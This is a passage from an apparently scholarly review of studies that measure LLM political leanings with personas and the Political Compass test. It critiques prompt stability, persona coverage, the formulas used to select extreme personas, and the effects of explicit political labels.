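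Newer models seem less sensitive to small wording changes, judging by the ten opening phrases Sakhawat and colleagues tried. But forced choice still leaves out a lot, since Bućan and colleagues' models often chose "neutral" when they could.

### Whether comparisons survive

Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that the compass positions they report come from forced choices. They argue that the comparisons are still fair because every model, persona and condition faces the same constraint. This holds only if the format shifts every position by the same amount, rather than affecting some personas more than others. For example, if it pushes both the default position and a persona two points to the left, the distance between them is still correct.

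The team's stability tests on 20,000 of the personas give some idea of how far this holds. In the first test, the team listed the four answers in the prompt in different orders. In the second, they kept the answers and reworded the instructions. One version asked for an opinion from the persona's perspective, another asked which position the persona "would most likely take", and a third began with "You are" followed by the description.

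For each model, they combined the changes into a stability score:

S = ¼ × [1/(1 + σₓ) + 1/(1 + σᵧ) + 1/(1 + J) + 1/(1 + δ)].

Here δ is how far the centre of the cloud of personas moved, in compass points, and σₓ and σᵧ show how much that movement varied between versions of the prompt on each axis. J, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the change in the shape of the cloud, from 0 for identical clouds to 1 for clouds with no overlap. A score of 1 means that nothing changed. These are the scores for five of the seven models:

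| Model | Answers reordered | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.712 | 0.800 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.886 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.925 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.803 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.894 | 0.800 |

Larger models were generally more stable when the order of the answers changed, although the small Zephyr did better than Llama-3.3-70B. This advantage disappeared under rewording. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 0.925 to 0.677, below the 0.730 of the 8-billion-parameter version, and the two Qwen models tied. The score is hard to interpret by itself because it combines distances with a measure that can't exceed 1. On the compass, the centre of Llama-3.1-70B's cloud moved by about 0.1 points under reordering and 0.7 under rewording.

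This is probably because the two tests measure different abilities. Reordering the options leaves the task unchanged, so a model only has to read them and ignore their position, which larger models tend to do better. Rewording changes the task slightly, because predicting what a Brazilian parent would say isn't quite the same as answering as one. A capable model may respond to that difference, in which case some of the lost stability comes from following the instructions more closely. Bernardelle and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Separate results for each wording would help test it, because if it's right, answers to the "You are" version should stay closer to the original than answers to the prediction version.

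The defence holds up reasonably well for comparisons between models. Rewording the prompt moved the personas' coordinates, but the models that spread their personas widely under the original prompt mostly still did so. The defence also holds for large effects. An explicit political label can move the average persona by several points, which a drift of 0.7 can't explain. A difference of half a point between two groups of personas is less reliable unless it also appears under other wordings.

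There is also direct evidence that a prompt's effect doesn't always cancel out. Kamal and colleagues trained their four models further on new text and measured the change in score under ten prompts. The size of the change depended significantly on the prompt in Gemma and Mistral, on both axes, but not in Falcon. They were studying training rather than personas, but the statistical question is the same.

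I think requiring a model to pick an answer is hardest to defend when researchers compare a persona with the model's default position. Without a persona, many models tend to discuss a statement instead of taking a side. They answer more readily with one, so the comparison may pair persona answers that the model would have given freely with default answers that it gave only because it had to choose. Comparing two versions of the same persona, such as a young mother, with different political labels largely avoids this. Researchers could estimate how large the problem is by letting a model answer freely for a few hundred personas and counting how often it declines.

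Letting a model answer freely, however, can leave some statements without a clear stance. In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote free answers and took no clear stance in about 35 per cent of them. These gaps also changed with the wording of the question. If a model skips mostly economic statements under one wording and mostly social ones under another, its two compass positions aren't comparable. The researchers switched to a version of the model with its refusal behaviour removed, which reduced the gaps to about 5 per cent. But when the original model did take a stance, the modified one gave the same answer only 68 per cent of the time.

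### What else moves the score

Kamal and colleagues use "factor" in their paper's title to mean anything that influences the compass score, and they test these influences with analysis of variance. Readers may mistake this for factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out whether a few hidden dimensions explain the answers to many questions. Factor analysis could show whether a model's 62 answers to the compass test really vary along an economic axis and a social one. Without it, the paper's results don't show that two axes are the right number for language models. The follow-up by Bućan and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since its models combined support for a powerful state with progressive morality, and the compass puts both on its social axis.

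Their most troubling result came from further training Mistral and Gemma on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising text. If the compass test measures political views, political text might change the scores, but neutral text shouldn't. In Mistral, all eight datasets changed both scores significantly. In Gemma, three of the four neutral datasets and three of the four political ones did. The training may have changed something unpolitical, such as how readily a model agrees. These were small, compressed models, so the result may not carry over to large ones, but it shows that a shift on the compass need not have a political cause.

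Even an unrelated paragraph, such as one about furniture, can change the score. D'Avenia and Basile put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each question and let the model answer in free text. Six articles were about household objects, six about kinds of music and six about American presidents. The researchers repeated each test with 40 combinations of question wording and pressure to take a stance, and used a second model to convert the replies into the four standard answers.

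In the modified Llama, the paragraph about tables moved the economic score 1.2 points to the right, and those about bottles and cups moved it about 1 point. The paragraph about gospel music moved the social score 1.5 points towards authoritarian. By comparison, the paragraph about Trump moved the model 5.3 points to the right and 3.0 points towards authoritarian, while the one about Obama moved it 1.6 points to the left. The paragraphs about household objects had little effect on Mistral, so the size of this problem depends on the model.

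Some replies suggest how this happens. The model sometimes treated the paragraph as a role, beginning one answer with "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends)", and sometimes used the object as an analogy.

Adding any text to a prompt can shift a position by about a point, so a prompt with no persona is a poor control for one with a long description. An unpolitical text of similar length, such as Bućan and colleagues' neutral persona, is a better control. That persona's effect on DeepSeek's answers corresponds to about 0.8 points on the compass's 20-point range. The prompt may also contain clues about who is asking, which can shift the answers.

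### Western questions and a public test

The compass test came out of arguments about Western party politics. The Political Compass website explains the social axis with the example of France's National Front, which is commonly called far right but has sometimes had economic policies to the left of the Socialist Party's. The test's statements have a similar background. One is that a one-party state avoids "the arguments that delay progress in a democratic political system". Someone who agrees with this in France is challenging the constitution, while someone who agrees in a one-party state may be expressing the official view.

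PersonaHub includes a historian from Ankara and a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and both have to answer these statements in English. A model might place the coach in the libertarian left because it draws on information about Sri Lankan politics, or because it interprets the statements as a Western respondent would. The coordinates alone can't show which. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that the Western framework and the use of English limit their findings, but they didn't test the effect of either. A first step could be to repeat the test in different languages and with different nationalities. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) have released code for such experiments in *ChadiHelwe/navigating_the_political_compass*.

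Memorisation is harder to rule out. The statements are public, and models' training data may include them along with people's answers and discussions of what each answer means. A model could therefore match "The freer the market, the freer the people" to the test and produce the answer that usually goes with a right-wing result. This would place the persona in the correct quadrant without the model inferring the persona's views on markets. Bernardelle and colleagues concede that they can't separate memorisation from more general associations between kinds of people and political views.

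The libertarian-left default probably doesn't come from memorising this one test, because similar leanings appear on other questionnaires. A stronger check for personas would be to write new statements on the same issues and see whether each persona stays in roughly the same place. The new statements would need their own scoring, and half should favour each side so that a habit of agreeing isn't mistaken for a political position.

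## Where unlabelled personas land and how extreme ones are selected

Bernardelle and colleagues scored all 200,000 PersonaHub descriptions on seven open models, and in every model most descriptions landed in the libertarian left. Models without a persona start there too, so a persona picked at random will usually move a model only within that quadrant. Comparing an authoritarian-right persona with a libertarian-left one therefore requires searching the collection for exceptions, and the search rule determines which descriptions represent each political position.

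### How far the personas spread

The team measured the spread in two ways. Dispersion is the average straight-line distance, in compass points, between a persona and the centre of the whole cloud. Coverage is the share of the map that the personas reach. To calculate it, the researchers lay a fixed grid over the compass, count the cells that contain at least one persona (m), and divide by the total number of cells (M):

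coverage = m / M.

They also calculate coverage within each quadrant. These are the results for personas without added labels:

| Model | Dispersion | Coverage | Least covered quadrant | Most covered quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.57 | 26.3% | 7.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 35.1% | 11.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 14.0% | 3.9% | 29.0% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 1.23 | 17.2% | 5.5% | 35.3% |
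| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.45 | 49.1% | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.38 | 46.4% | 34.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.28 | 36.7% | 20.8% | 55.7% |

One persona is enough to fill a cell, so coverage depends heavily on outliers. The team's density maps used a 35 by 35 grid, or 1,225 cells. On a grid of that size, 14 per cent coverage is about 171 cells, which 171 personas could fill even if the other 199,829 were all in one of those cells. Coverage also tends to rise with the number of personas, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both played the same number.

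Coverage can grow with model size even when dispersion doesn't. Llama-3.1-70B covers 49 per cent of the map and the 8B version covers 35 per cent, yet the larger model's personas are on average slightly closer to their centre. Bernardelle and colleagues write in their discussion that larger models also show greater dispersion, but within model families their figures support this only for Qwen. Llama's extra coverage seems to come from a minority of personas that move much further, especially into quadrants that the small model barely reaches.

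An early version of the paper suggests that Qwen2.5-7B has such a narrow range because Chinese regulation encourages caution about politics. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same developer's 72-billion-parameter model covers more of the map than Llama-3.1-8B. The measurement also depends on the procedure. In Bernardelle and colleagues' 2024 study, Qwen2.5-7B had a dispersion of 1.56 on the same collection, about twice the later value, and its cloud looked much like Mistral's and Llama's. Dispersion for the other three small models differed by less than a quarter of a point between the studies. The 2024 paper includes "Instruct" in the names of the Mistral and Llama models but not the Qwen model, so the team may have used Qwen's base version the first time.

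The 2024 study also found that the four clouds resembled one another but differed from the models' default positions. If very different descriptions all move a model to roughly the same region, some of the movement probably comes from the instruction to play any persona at all. This is another reason to compare personas with one another, or with a persona that has no political content, before comparing them with the default.

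PersonaHub's mix of people might explain the crowding. To check, Bernardelle and colleagues repeated the exercise with Nemotron-Personas-USA, a collection that takes account of population statistics. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes the general method behind such data, in which a program draws a record's attributes from chosen distributions and a language model then writes the text. Bernardelle's team sampled 20,000 Nemotron personas, joined each one's general description to its professional one, and compared the results with 20,000 random personas from PersonaHub.

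Both collections landed mostly in the libertarian left, and larger models again spread their personas more widely. The maps show that the two collections differed in density and spread, but there is no measure of the difference. About half of American voters choose the Republican Party, so if models could infer people's politics from their lives, a collection meant to resemble the American population should not end up in one corner. More likely, the descriptions contain too little political information and the models give something close to their usual answers.

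There is little evidence on newer commercial models. Bernardelle and colleagues gave 100 PersonaHub personas to GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, and the answers varied noticeably between personas. But 100 personas can fill at most 100 cells, so this test reveals little about the model's coverage.

### Business, history and politics

Within the cloud, a persona's subject matter makes a difference. Bernardelle and colleagues converted each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar vectors into 15 themes. They settled on 15 after inspecting the typical words of the groups, so another team could reasonably have drawn the lines elsewhere. For each theme, they then looked for cells of the map with more or fewer personas than expected:

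Z = (F − N·p) / √(N·p·(1 − p)).

Here N is the number of personas in the theme, p is the share of the whole collection that falls in the cell, and F is the number of the theme's personas in that cell. Suppose a cell on the economic right holds 1 per cent of the whole collection. About 178 of the 17,841 business personas should then fall there. If 250 do, Z is about 5.4, which is far too high to be due to chance.

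A high Z is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may not be large. The cell in this example holds 40 per cent more business personas than expected. The same excess in games, the smallest theme, would give a Z of only about 2.7 because that theme has just 4,514 personas. The maps therefore can't show how many compass points a typical business persona moves.

Business personas gather to the right of the cloud's centre and history personas to the left, in both the Llama and the Qwen models examined. Personas from the political theme are overrepresented in the upper-right and lower-left corners. Their average could still lie near the middle, so a map of the whole distribution is more informative here than a mean. These patterns are stronger in the 70-billion-parameter models and faint in Qwen2.5-7B.

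Most of the difference comes from a few statements, mainly economic ones. History personas agree more than average that corporations need environmental regulation, that it is sad to see drinking water become a branded product, and that land shouldn't be a commodity. Business personas agree less with the statements on water and land, and more that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. In some models, they also agree more that businesspeople and manufacturers matter more than writers and artists, though this could reflect professional pride as easily as ideology.

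The history theme includes people with stated politics, such as the socialist historian from Oxford, so we can't conclude from this that the word "historian" makes a model left-wing. Isolating the effect of the occupation would require removing those descriptions, or keeping a sentence fixed and changing only the job. Bernardelle and colleagues did neither, and they describe the theme results as associations.

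### A rule for finding extreme personas

A persona's theme affects where it lands on the compass, but a random sample of business personas would still represent the economic right poorly. In two studies of hate-speech detection, Stefano Civelli and his co-authors selected personas individually instead. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) kept 15 personas from each quadrant and used one model, IDEFICS-3, which reads both images and text. Their later study, of six models, used the same formula to keep 100 from each quadrant.

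The formula combines two measurements. Extremity is the distance of a persona at (x, y) from the centre of the compass:

E = √(x² + y²).

The other measures quadrant clarity, through the persona's distance from the diagonal that runs from the centre of the compass to the quadrant's outer corner. In the authoritarian right and the libertarian left, this is

A = |y − x| / √2,

and in the authoritarian left and libertarian right it is

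A = |y + x| / √2.

Civelli and colleagues call A an "alignment score", which is slightly confusing because a persona exactly on the diagonal has an A of zero. To combine the two, they divide E by the largest E in the same quadrant and A by the largest A in that quadrant. With Ê and Â for the results, the final score is

S = 0.6 × Ê + 0.4 × (1 − Â).

The top 100 personas by S in each quadrant are selected separately for each model, so every model has its own 400 "corner" personas.

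A second rule ignores the social axis and takes the 200 personas with the lowest economic scores and the 200 with the highest in each model. Each rule selects up to 400 personas per model, and the sets chosen by the two rules can overlap. The University of Queensland's (2026) public description of the research mentions 400 of the more "extreme" positions, which may suggest that the same 400 personas were used throughout.

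The economic rule ignores the social score rather than holding it constant, so it doesn't quite isolate the effect of economic polarisation, although Civelli and colleagues write that it does. Most personas are in the libertarian left, so the 200 furthest left are probably strongly libertarian too. If many of the 200 furthest right are authoritarian, the two groups differ on both axes. Matching each left-wing persona with a right-wing one that has a similar social score would better isolate the economic effect.

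### What "clear" means under the formula

An invented quadrant shows how the corner rule works. Suppose that the most extreme persona in the authoritarian right has an E of 10 and that the one furthest from the diagonal has an A of 5. Three other personas would score as follows:

| Position | E | A | Points for extremity | Points for clarity | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 8.49 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
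| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| (9, 2) | 9.22 | 4.95 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The persona at (6, 6), which is strongly right-wing and strongly authoritarian, wins easily, as the researchers presumably wanted. But the near-centrist at (2, 2) narrowly beats (9, 2), a persona with very right-wing economic views. Every persona on the diagonal gets 0.40 for clarity however weak its opinions are, which can make up for a lack of extremity.

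"Clear" here means that the economic and social scores are equally strong. Someone at (9, 2) doesn't meet this definition, despite having clear economic views in the ordinary sense. Ranking this person low could be justified, because a social score of 2 is barely authoritarian and the quadrant is supposed to represent both right-wing and authoritarian views. But someone at (2, 2) meets the definition while being no more authoritarian and much less right-wing. Civelli and colleagues say in their first study that the method minimises "ambiguous or centrist positions", which the formula alone doesn't guarantee.

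Part of the trouble is that clarity is measured as a distance. Personas at (1.5, 0.3) and (7.5, 1.5) are equally lopsided, since both have an economic score five times their social score. But the first gets 0.33 points for clarity and the second only 0.06, because a persona near the centre of the map is always close to any line through the centre. Dividing A by the persona's own E would measure lopsidedness directly and treat the two alike.

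The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are also less informative than they look. With maxima of 10 and 5, a point of extremity adds 0.06 to the score and a point of distance from the diagonal subtracts 0.08, so distance has the larger effect per point despite its smaller weight. These values can change when a single persona is added. If one more persona landed at (9.95, 0.05), the largest A in the quadrant would rise from 5 to 7, and the score at (9, 2) would go from 0.56 to 0.67. The persona at (9, 2) would then comfortably beat the one at (2, 2), even though neither had changed its answers.

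Because scores are scaled within each quadrant, a persona can also rank as extreme in one quadrant with answers that would look mild in another. In a quadrant where no persona is more than 3 points from the centre, for example, (2, 2) scores 0.97 instead of 0.57. Personas on the diagonal have equal scores on the two axes, but these mean equally strong views only if a point on the economic axis is comparable to a point on the authoritarian axis. The compass test's weights are private, so they give no particular reason to believe this.

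How much this matters depends on the number of personas competing for the 100 places. In a quadrant with 20,000 personas, only the top 0.5 per cent are selected, and there are probably enough strong, balanced ones to exclude any near (2, 2). In a quadrant with 150, two-thirds are selected. The libertarian left won't run short of personas, but thinly populated quadrants could. In the larger mapping by Bernardelle and colleagues, the two least covered quadrants for Qwen2.5-7B had personas in only 3.9 and 5.9 per cent of their cells. Civelli and colleagues instead used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also reads images. They also used both Llama 3.1 models from the mapping. The problem should be smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version, which had personas in at least 38 per cent of the cells in every quadrant.

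Coverage doesn't show how many personas fall in each quadrant, because a cell with one persona counts the same as a cell with a thousand. It would be more useful to report the number in each quadrant and the lowest E among the selected personas. A simple fix would be to require a minimum score on both axes, such as 4 points, before ranking the personas. If only 30 personas in a quadrant qualified, the researchers could use those 30 and report that number.

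### The people who were selected

The two studies by Civelli and colleagues print the same twelve example personas word for word, three from each quadrant. The examples probably come from the first study, which used only IDEFICS-3. The later study doesn't state which of its six models placed them where they are. This table shortens the descriptions and adds a judgement of their political content:

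| Quadrant | Persona | Political content of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | Local politician who values a pastor's endorsement for a conservative agenda | Conservative and religious |
| Authoritarian right | Graduate who idolises her supervisor's conservative views on science | The word "conservative", applied to science |
| Authoritarian right | Business developer who wants investment whatever the environmental cost | Economic only |
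| Authoritarian left | Senior military strategist who believes in strong defence | Military, nothing on economics |
| Authoritarian left | Traditionalist school principal who resists change | Tradition, nothing on economics |
| Authoritarian left | Young adult drawn to a cult leader's philosophy | Perhaps obedience, nothing on economics |
| Libertarian right | Department head who doubts that e-learning works | None |
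| Libertarian right | Fuel broker who competes aggressively for contracts | Business, nothing on personal freedom |
| Libertarian right | Telecoms representative who wants looser rules for satellites | Deregulation |
| Libertarian left | Graduate student who organises protests for fair working conditions | Labour rights and protest |
| Libertarian left | Sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball | None |
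| Libertarian left | Socialist who argues that free trade causes inequality | Left-wing economics |

Of these, the socialist and the politician with the pastor seem sensible choices. The "discriminant sports fan" (presumably meaning "discriminating") is harder to defend, because nothing in the description concerns politics. Yet the model's answers put the fan among the strongest examples of the libertarian left in a collection of 200,000.

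The model's default position explains part of this, since a persona without political content should end up in the libertarian left. It doesn't explain why this fan outranked thousands of other personas with equally unpolitical hobbies. Perhaps the model associates indifference to college sport with a certain kind of educated liberal, or the odd word "discriminant" affected some answers. The ranking could also be an accident of the prompt. A researcher could test these explanations by making the fan like college basketball, correcting "discriminant", and running the 62 statements again.

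The three authoritarian-left examples have a more systematic problem. All have some connection with authority, tradition or obedience, but none mentions redistribution, public ownership or any other economic question. Their left-wing economics may be left over from the model's default. Suppose a model's usual position is (−4, −4). If a description of a military strategist moves it 8 points up the social axis and leaves economics unchanged, the persona lands at (−4, +4), which is on the diagonal and gets the maximum clarity score. This measure could therefore rate a persona as clearly authoritarian left even if the model had no information about its economics.

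The libertarian right may have the opposite problem, with business descriptions that change only the economic score. Twelve examples are too few to show how common either problem is, but the scores can show this. If the selected authoritarian-left personas are no further left than the average persona for the same model, their economic position probably comes from the model. This objection applies less to the authoritarian right, because a persona has to move the model on both axes to get there.

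In all of these cases, the filter uses only the model's answers, not the text of the personas. Civelli and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic personas may miss the complexity of real people, but say they are interested in the overall distribution of political leanings rather than particular descriptions. This defence is reasonable for a map of 200,000 personas, where a few strange cases hardly matter, but much weaker for 15 or 100 personas taken from the edge of the map, where strange cases are most likely to appear.

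### Circularity and noise

Under this procedure, an "authoritarian-right persona" is a description that led a particular model to give authoritarian-right answers. Civelli and colleagues use such personas to label hateful posts and images, so their main results aren't true by construction, as a finding that personas can move the model to that corner would be. The results can show whether descriptions that shift a model's questionnaire answers also shift its labels, but not how a conservative moderator would label the posts, because nobody has established that the descriptions resemble conservatives.

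Repeating the selection for each model ensures that every model is tested with personas that are extreme by its own answers, but it makes models harder to compare. Llama's authoritarian right and Qwen's may consist of different personas, so a difference in their labels could come from the models or from the descriptions. Model size also complicates comparison. Civelli and colleagues report that larger models show stronger agreement within each quadrant, which may be partly because larger models place personas further into the corners and so start with more extreme groups. Running every model on one shared set of personas, in addition to its own set, would separate these explanations.

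Measurement noise also biases the selection of extreme personas. A persona's measured position depends on its description, but also on incidental details such as the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. The personas at the very edge of the map are disproportionately those that these details pushed outwards. If measured again, they should on average land closer to the centre, an effect called regression to the mean.

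Suppose that real differences between personas on one axis have a standard deviation of 1 point, that accidental effects of the prompt add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that both are normally distributed. The top 100 of 200,000 personas would then score about 4.0 points above the average. If the same 100 were retested with new errors, they would average about 3.2 points above it, a fifth less, and some would drop much more.

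Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this, because accidental results repeat too. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which compares model predictions with people's survey answers, explains that stable signal can't be separated from noise using a single answer, but both can be estimated from repeated answers. In its data on people's answers, 61.2 per cent of the variation left after subtracting each question's average was stable, and the rest was noise. For a persona, the equivalent of asking a person twice is to repeat the question with a change that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options.

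Making a model's answers more varied can make the selection of extreme personas worse. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) examined common ways of making simulated respondents less uniform, including higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and added backstories. These methods increased variety mainly by adding noise. On Qwen, when questions were repeated after a simulated or actual interval of ten days, the reliability of answers fell to between 33 and 59 per cent of the human level. Spreading personas out in this way would put more of them near the edges of the cloud, and a larger proportion of those would be there by chance.

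### How to check a selection

The easiest check is to select personas with some statements and measure them with others. For example, a researcher could choose the 100 personas with the most authoritarian-right answers to half of the compass test, then calculate their position from the other half. Personas that were extreme by chance would move back towards the centre. Each half would need a similar mixture of economic and social statements, and of statements that favour each side. The answers that Bernardelle and colleagues released are enough for this check, so it needs no new model runs. However, the test has so few economic statements that each half would give only a rough economic score. Newly written statements would be better, and would also help against memorisation.

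Held-out statements can show that a persona reliably produces left-wing answers, but not that its description gives the model a good reason for them. The sports fan's placement in the libertarian left would still be odd even if it held on every new statement.

That requires somebody to read the text. Raters who haven't seen the compass scores could judge each description separately on economics and on authority, or answer "no information". The socialist would get a definite economic rating, while the sports fan and the doubter of e-learning would presumably get "no information" on both. A few people could rate all 400 personas per model. A second language model could do it more cheaply, but it might share the first model's stereotypes and infer politics from the same apolitical details.

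Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, give an example of a text check. They asked a model, gpt-oss-20b, to play 791 personas and place each one on a left–right scale from 1 to 10, then used the answers to divide the personas into left, centre and right. They describe the placement as "the model's reading of the persona", and they tested it against the numerical scores for moral values that some of the descriptions included. Higher scores for care and equality went with placements further left, and higher scores for authority, loyalty and proportionality with placements further right. The rank correlations ranged from −0.87 to 0.67, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one.

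PersonaHub's one-sentence descriptions have no moral scores, so ratings would have to take their place. The lack of information about values may also help explain why PersonaHub's personas cluster in one corner of the compass. Among Yeste and colleagues' personas with moral scores, 39 per cent were on the left, 26 per cent in the centre and 35 per cent on the right. The model, personas and question differ from those in the compass studies, but a model given plenty of information about values evidently doesn't have to put nearly everyone on the left.

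Outside raters can also judge what a persona does after it has been selected. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with observers' ratings for personas with different intensities of ADHD symptoms. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variation in the questionnaire answers and 89.5 per cent in the ratings, while the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered little. Those personas were written to differ in intensity, so such close agreement would be surprising for a persona such as a sports fan, whose description doesn't state a political position. But the design would suit political personas well. Each one could discuss taxes or policing in free text, and raters could place it on the compass without knowing its score.

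Agreement between models is the easiest to measure. Suppose two models each put the same 50,000 personas in the libertarian left and each select 100 of them. If the selections were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.2 personas. An overlap of 30 would be strong evidence that something in the descriptions, rather than an accident in one model, had produced the extreme scores. Both models could still have learned the same stereotype from similar text, so agreement between models works best alongside human ratings. The published answers from seven models are enough to count this overlap for every quadrant.

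## How far explicit political personas move a model's answers

Most unlabelled personas stay in the libertarian left, so researchers who want answers from elsewhere on the compass usually state the persona's politics in the prompt. They have tried short labels, lists of policy positions, example answers and whole paragraphs. The stronger versions move most models a long way. But some labels have moved small models in the wrong direction, and two reasonable ways of measuring the movement can give different results for which direction is easier to move a model in.

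### Labels on 200,000 personas

Bernardelle and colleagues gave each of their 200,000 personas two labels in turn, "right leaning authoritarian" and "left leaning libertarian". They then subtracted the persona's position without a label from its position with one. These are the average shifts in compass points, with positive numbers for right and authoritarian:

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
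|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. Llama-3.1-70B moved 4.67 points to the right and 7.18 points towards authoritarian, a straight-line distance of 8.6 points. Without a label, its personas were on average 1.4 points from their central position, so adding three words about politics moved the model's answers much more than the ordinary differences between persona descriptions did.

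Larger models generally moved further, most clearly on the social axis. But only two model families include both a small and a large model, and developers may train the two sizes differently. Bernardelle and colleagues therefore don't present this pattern as a general rule.

The left-libertarian label made every model more libertarian, but it moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. It moved Qwen2.5-7B 2.83 points to the right, further than the right-wing label did. That shift was nearly four times the typical spread of the model's personas, so hardly any of them can have moved left. Mistral's average shift was 0.68 points to the right with a standard deviation of 1.43, so if the shifts were roughly normally distributed, about a third of its personas moved left.

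The labels also changed how much the personas differed from one another. In Llama-3.1-70B, the personas' average distance from their centre fell from 1.4 points to 0.7 with the left-libertarian label and rose to 2.3 with the right-authoritarian one. The other two large models showed the same pattern. The rest of the description therefore still matters after "right leaning authoritarian" is added. Perhaps a conservative police officer moves all the way to the right-authoritarian corner while the socialist historian from Oxford moves only part of the way, which could be checked against the published answers.

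A small test on GPT-5.1, with 100 personas, gave similar results. Both labels moved the model in the intended direction, and the right-authoritarian label moved it visibly further.

### An earlier result with the opposite sign

In their 2024 study, Bernardelle and colleagues had already tried both labels on the four small models. The right-authoritarian results agree in direction with the later ones, although Llama's economic shift was only half as large (2.19 points instead of 4.52). The left-libertarian results do not agree:

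| Model | Economic shift, 2024 study | Economic shift, later study | Social shift, 2024 study | Social shift, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −2.18 | +0.68 | −1.57 | −1.25 |
| Llama | +0.16 | −0.74 | +0.68 | −0.95 |
| Qwen | −0.15 | +2.83 | +0.47 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr | −1.99 | +1.12 | −1.27 | −1.09 |

The economic shift has the opposite sign in all four models, and the social shift does in two. The team, questionnaire and persona collection were the same, so this is a reason not to read much into how a small model responds to one wording of a label.

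The later study added "leaning" to the labels "left libertarian" and "right authoritarian", used cleaned persona descriptions, and introduced constrained decoding, whereas the 2024 study had prompted the models to choose from a list of answers. It may also have used a different version of Qwen. Nobody has tested these changes one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown. Cleaning alone is unlikely to be the cause, because apart from capitals and punctuation it altered only 5 per cent of the descriptions, too few to change an average by 3 points.

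One hypothesis is that small models associate "libertarian" with support for free markets. The new wording could have strengthened this association. "Left libertarian" names an existing political tradition, but in "left leaning libertarian" the main word is "libertarian", and "left leaning" only qualifies it. This would fit the results for Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr, which all moved right under the new wording, but not for Llama, which went from a very slight shift to the right to a modest one to the left.

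The economic shifts are less likely to come from a change in how readily the models agree with statements. In the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, 18 statements count towards the economic score, including a few outside the economic theme. Agreement is the left-wing answer to nine of them and the right-wing answer to the other nine, so a model that simply disagreed more often would barely move on this axis. The most direct test would replace "libertarian" with "anti-authoritarian" and change nothing else.

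### When "left" and "right" do very little

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects from labels. The researchers used 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They told each model in the system prompt to answer as someone with a left or right ideology, then compared the number of "yes" answers. That number barely changed for most models, including GPT-4.1. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and, surprisingly, the small Gemma 2 2B.

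The team then added the person's positions on nine topics, such as abortion, gun control and climate change, but this made little difference. A third method worked better. The user prompt contained a few political questions with the answers already filled in, and the model had to answer the next one. The answers moved further as the number of examples increased from one to nine.

But a check on the questions casts doubt on much of that success. The researchers rewrote each question so that "no" became the pro-freedom answer. A model that had picked up a political position from the examples should have switched its answers. Instead, most models now moved opposite to the expected political direction. Only Gemma and the two GPT-5 models kept their direction.

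Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training. A simpler possibility is that the examples changed how readily the models said "yes", whatever the question meant. But the team had mixed "yes" and "no" among the example answers to keep the models from simply copying them, so it isn't clear why the examples would have this effect. Either way, a change in answers that reverses when someone rewords the question is poor evidence of a political shift.

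In their final experiment, which mixed both versions of the questions, the GPT-5 models moved on both axes in all six languages tested. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English, although it moved 5 to 7 points under Bernardelle and colleagues' right-authoritarian label. The two tests differ in several ways. The final experiment used example answers instead of a label. Its yes-or-no answers also change only when a model switches sides, while the compass test registers a move from "agree" to "strongly agree". And the words "left" and "right" give little indication of how to answer some of the questions on personal freedom, such as whether all voluntary sports should be legal however violent they are, while "authoritarian" is a clearer guide.

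### Whole paragraphs and the 88 per cent figure

The strongest evidence on commercial models comes from Bućan and colleagues, who tested seven of them in May 2026 with paragraph-length personas in the system prompt. Each model answered 70 questions ten times under each of 12 political personas and ten times with no persona, for a total of 63,700 answers.

To find out what determined the scores, the team divided up their variation. For each axis, the share due to personas is

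η² = (variation between the persona averages) / (total variation),

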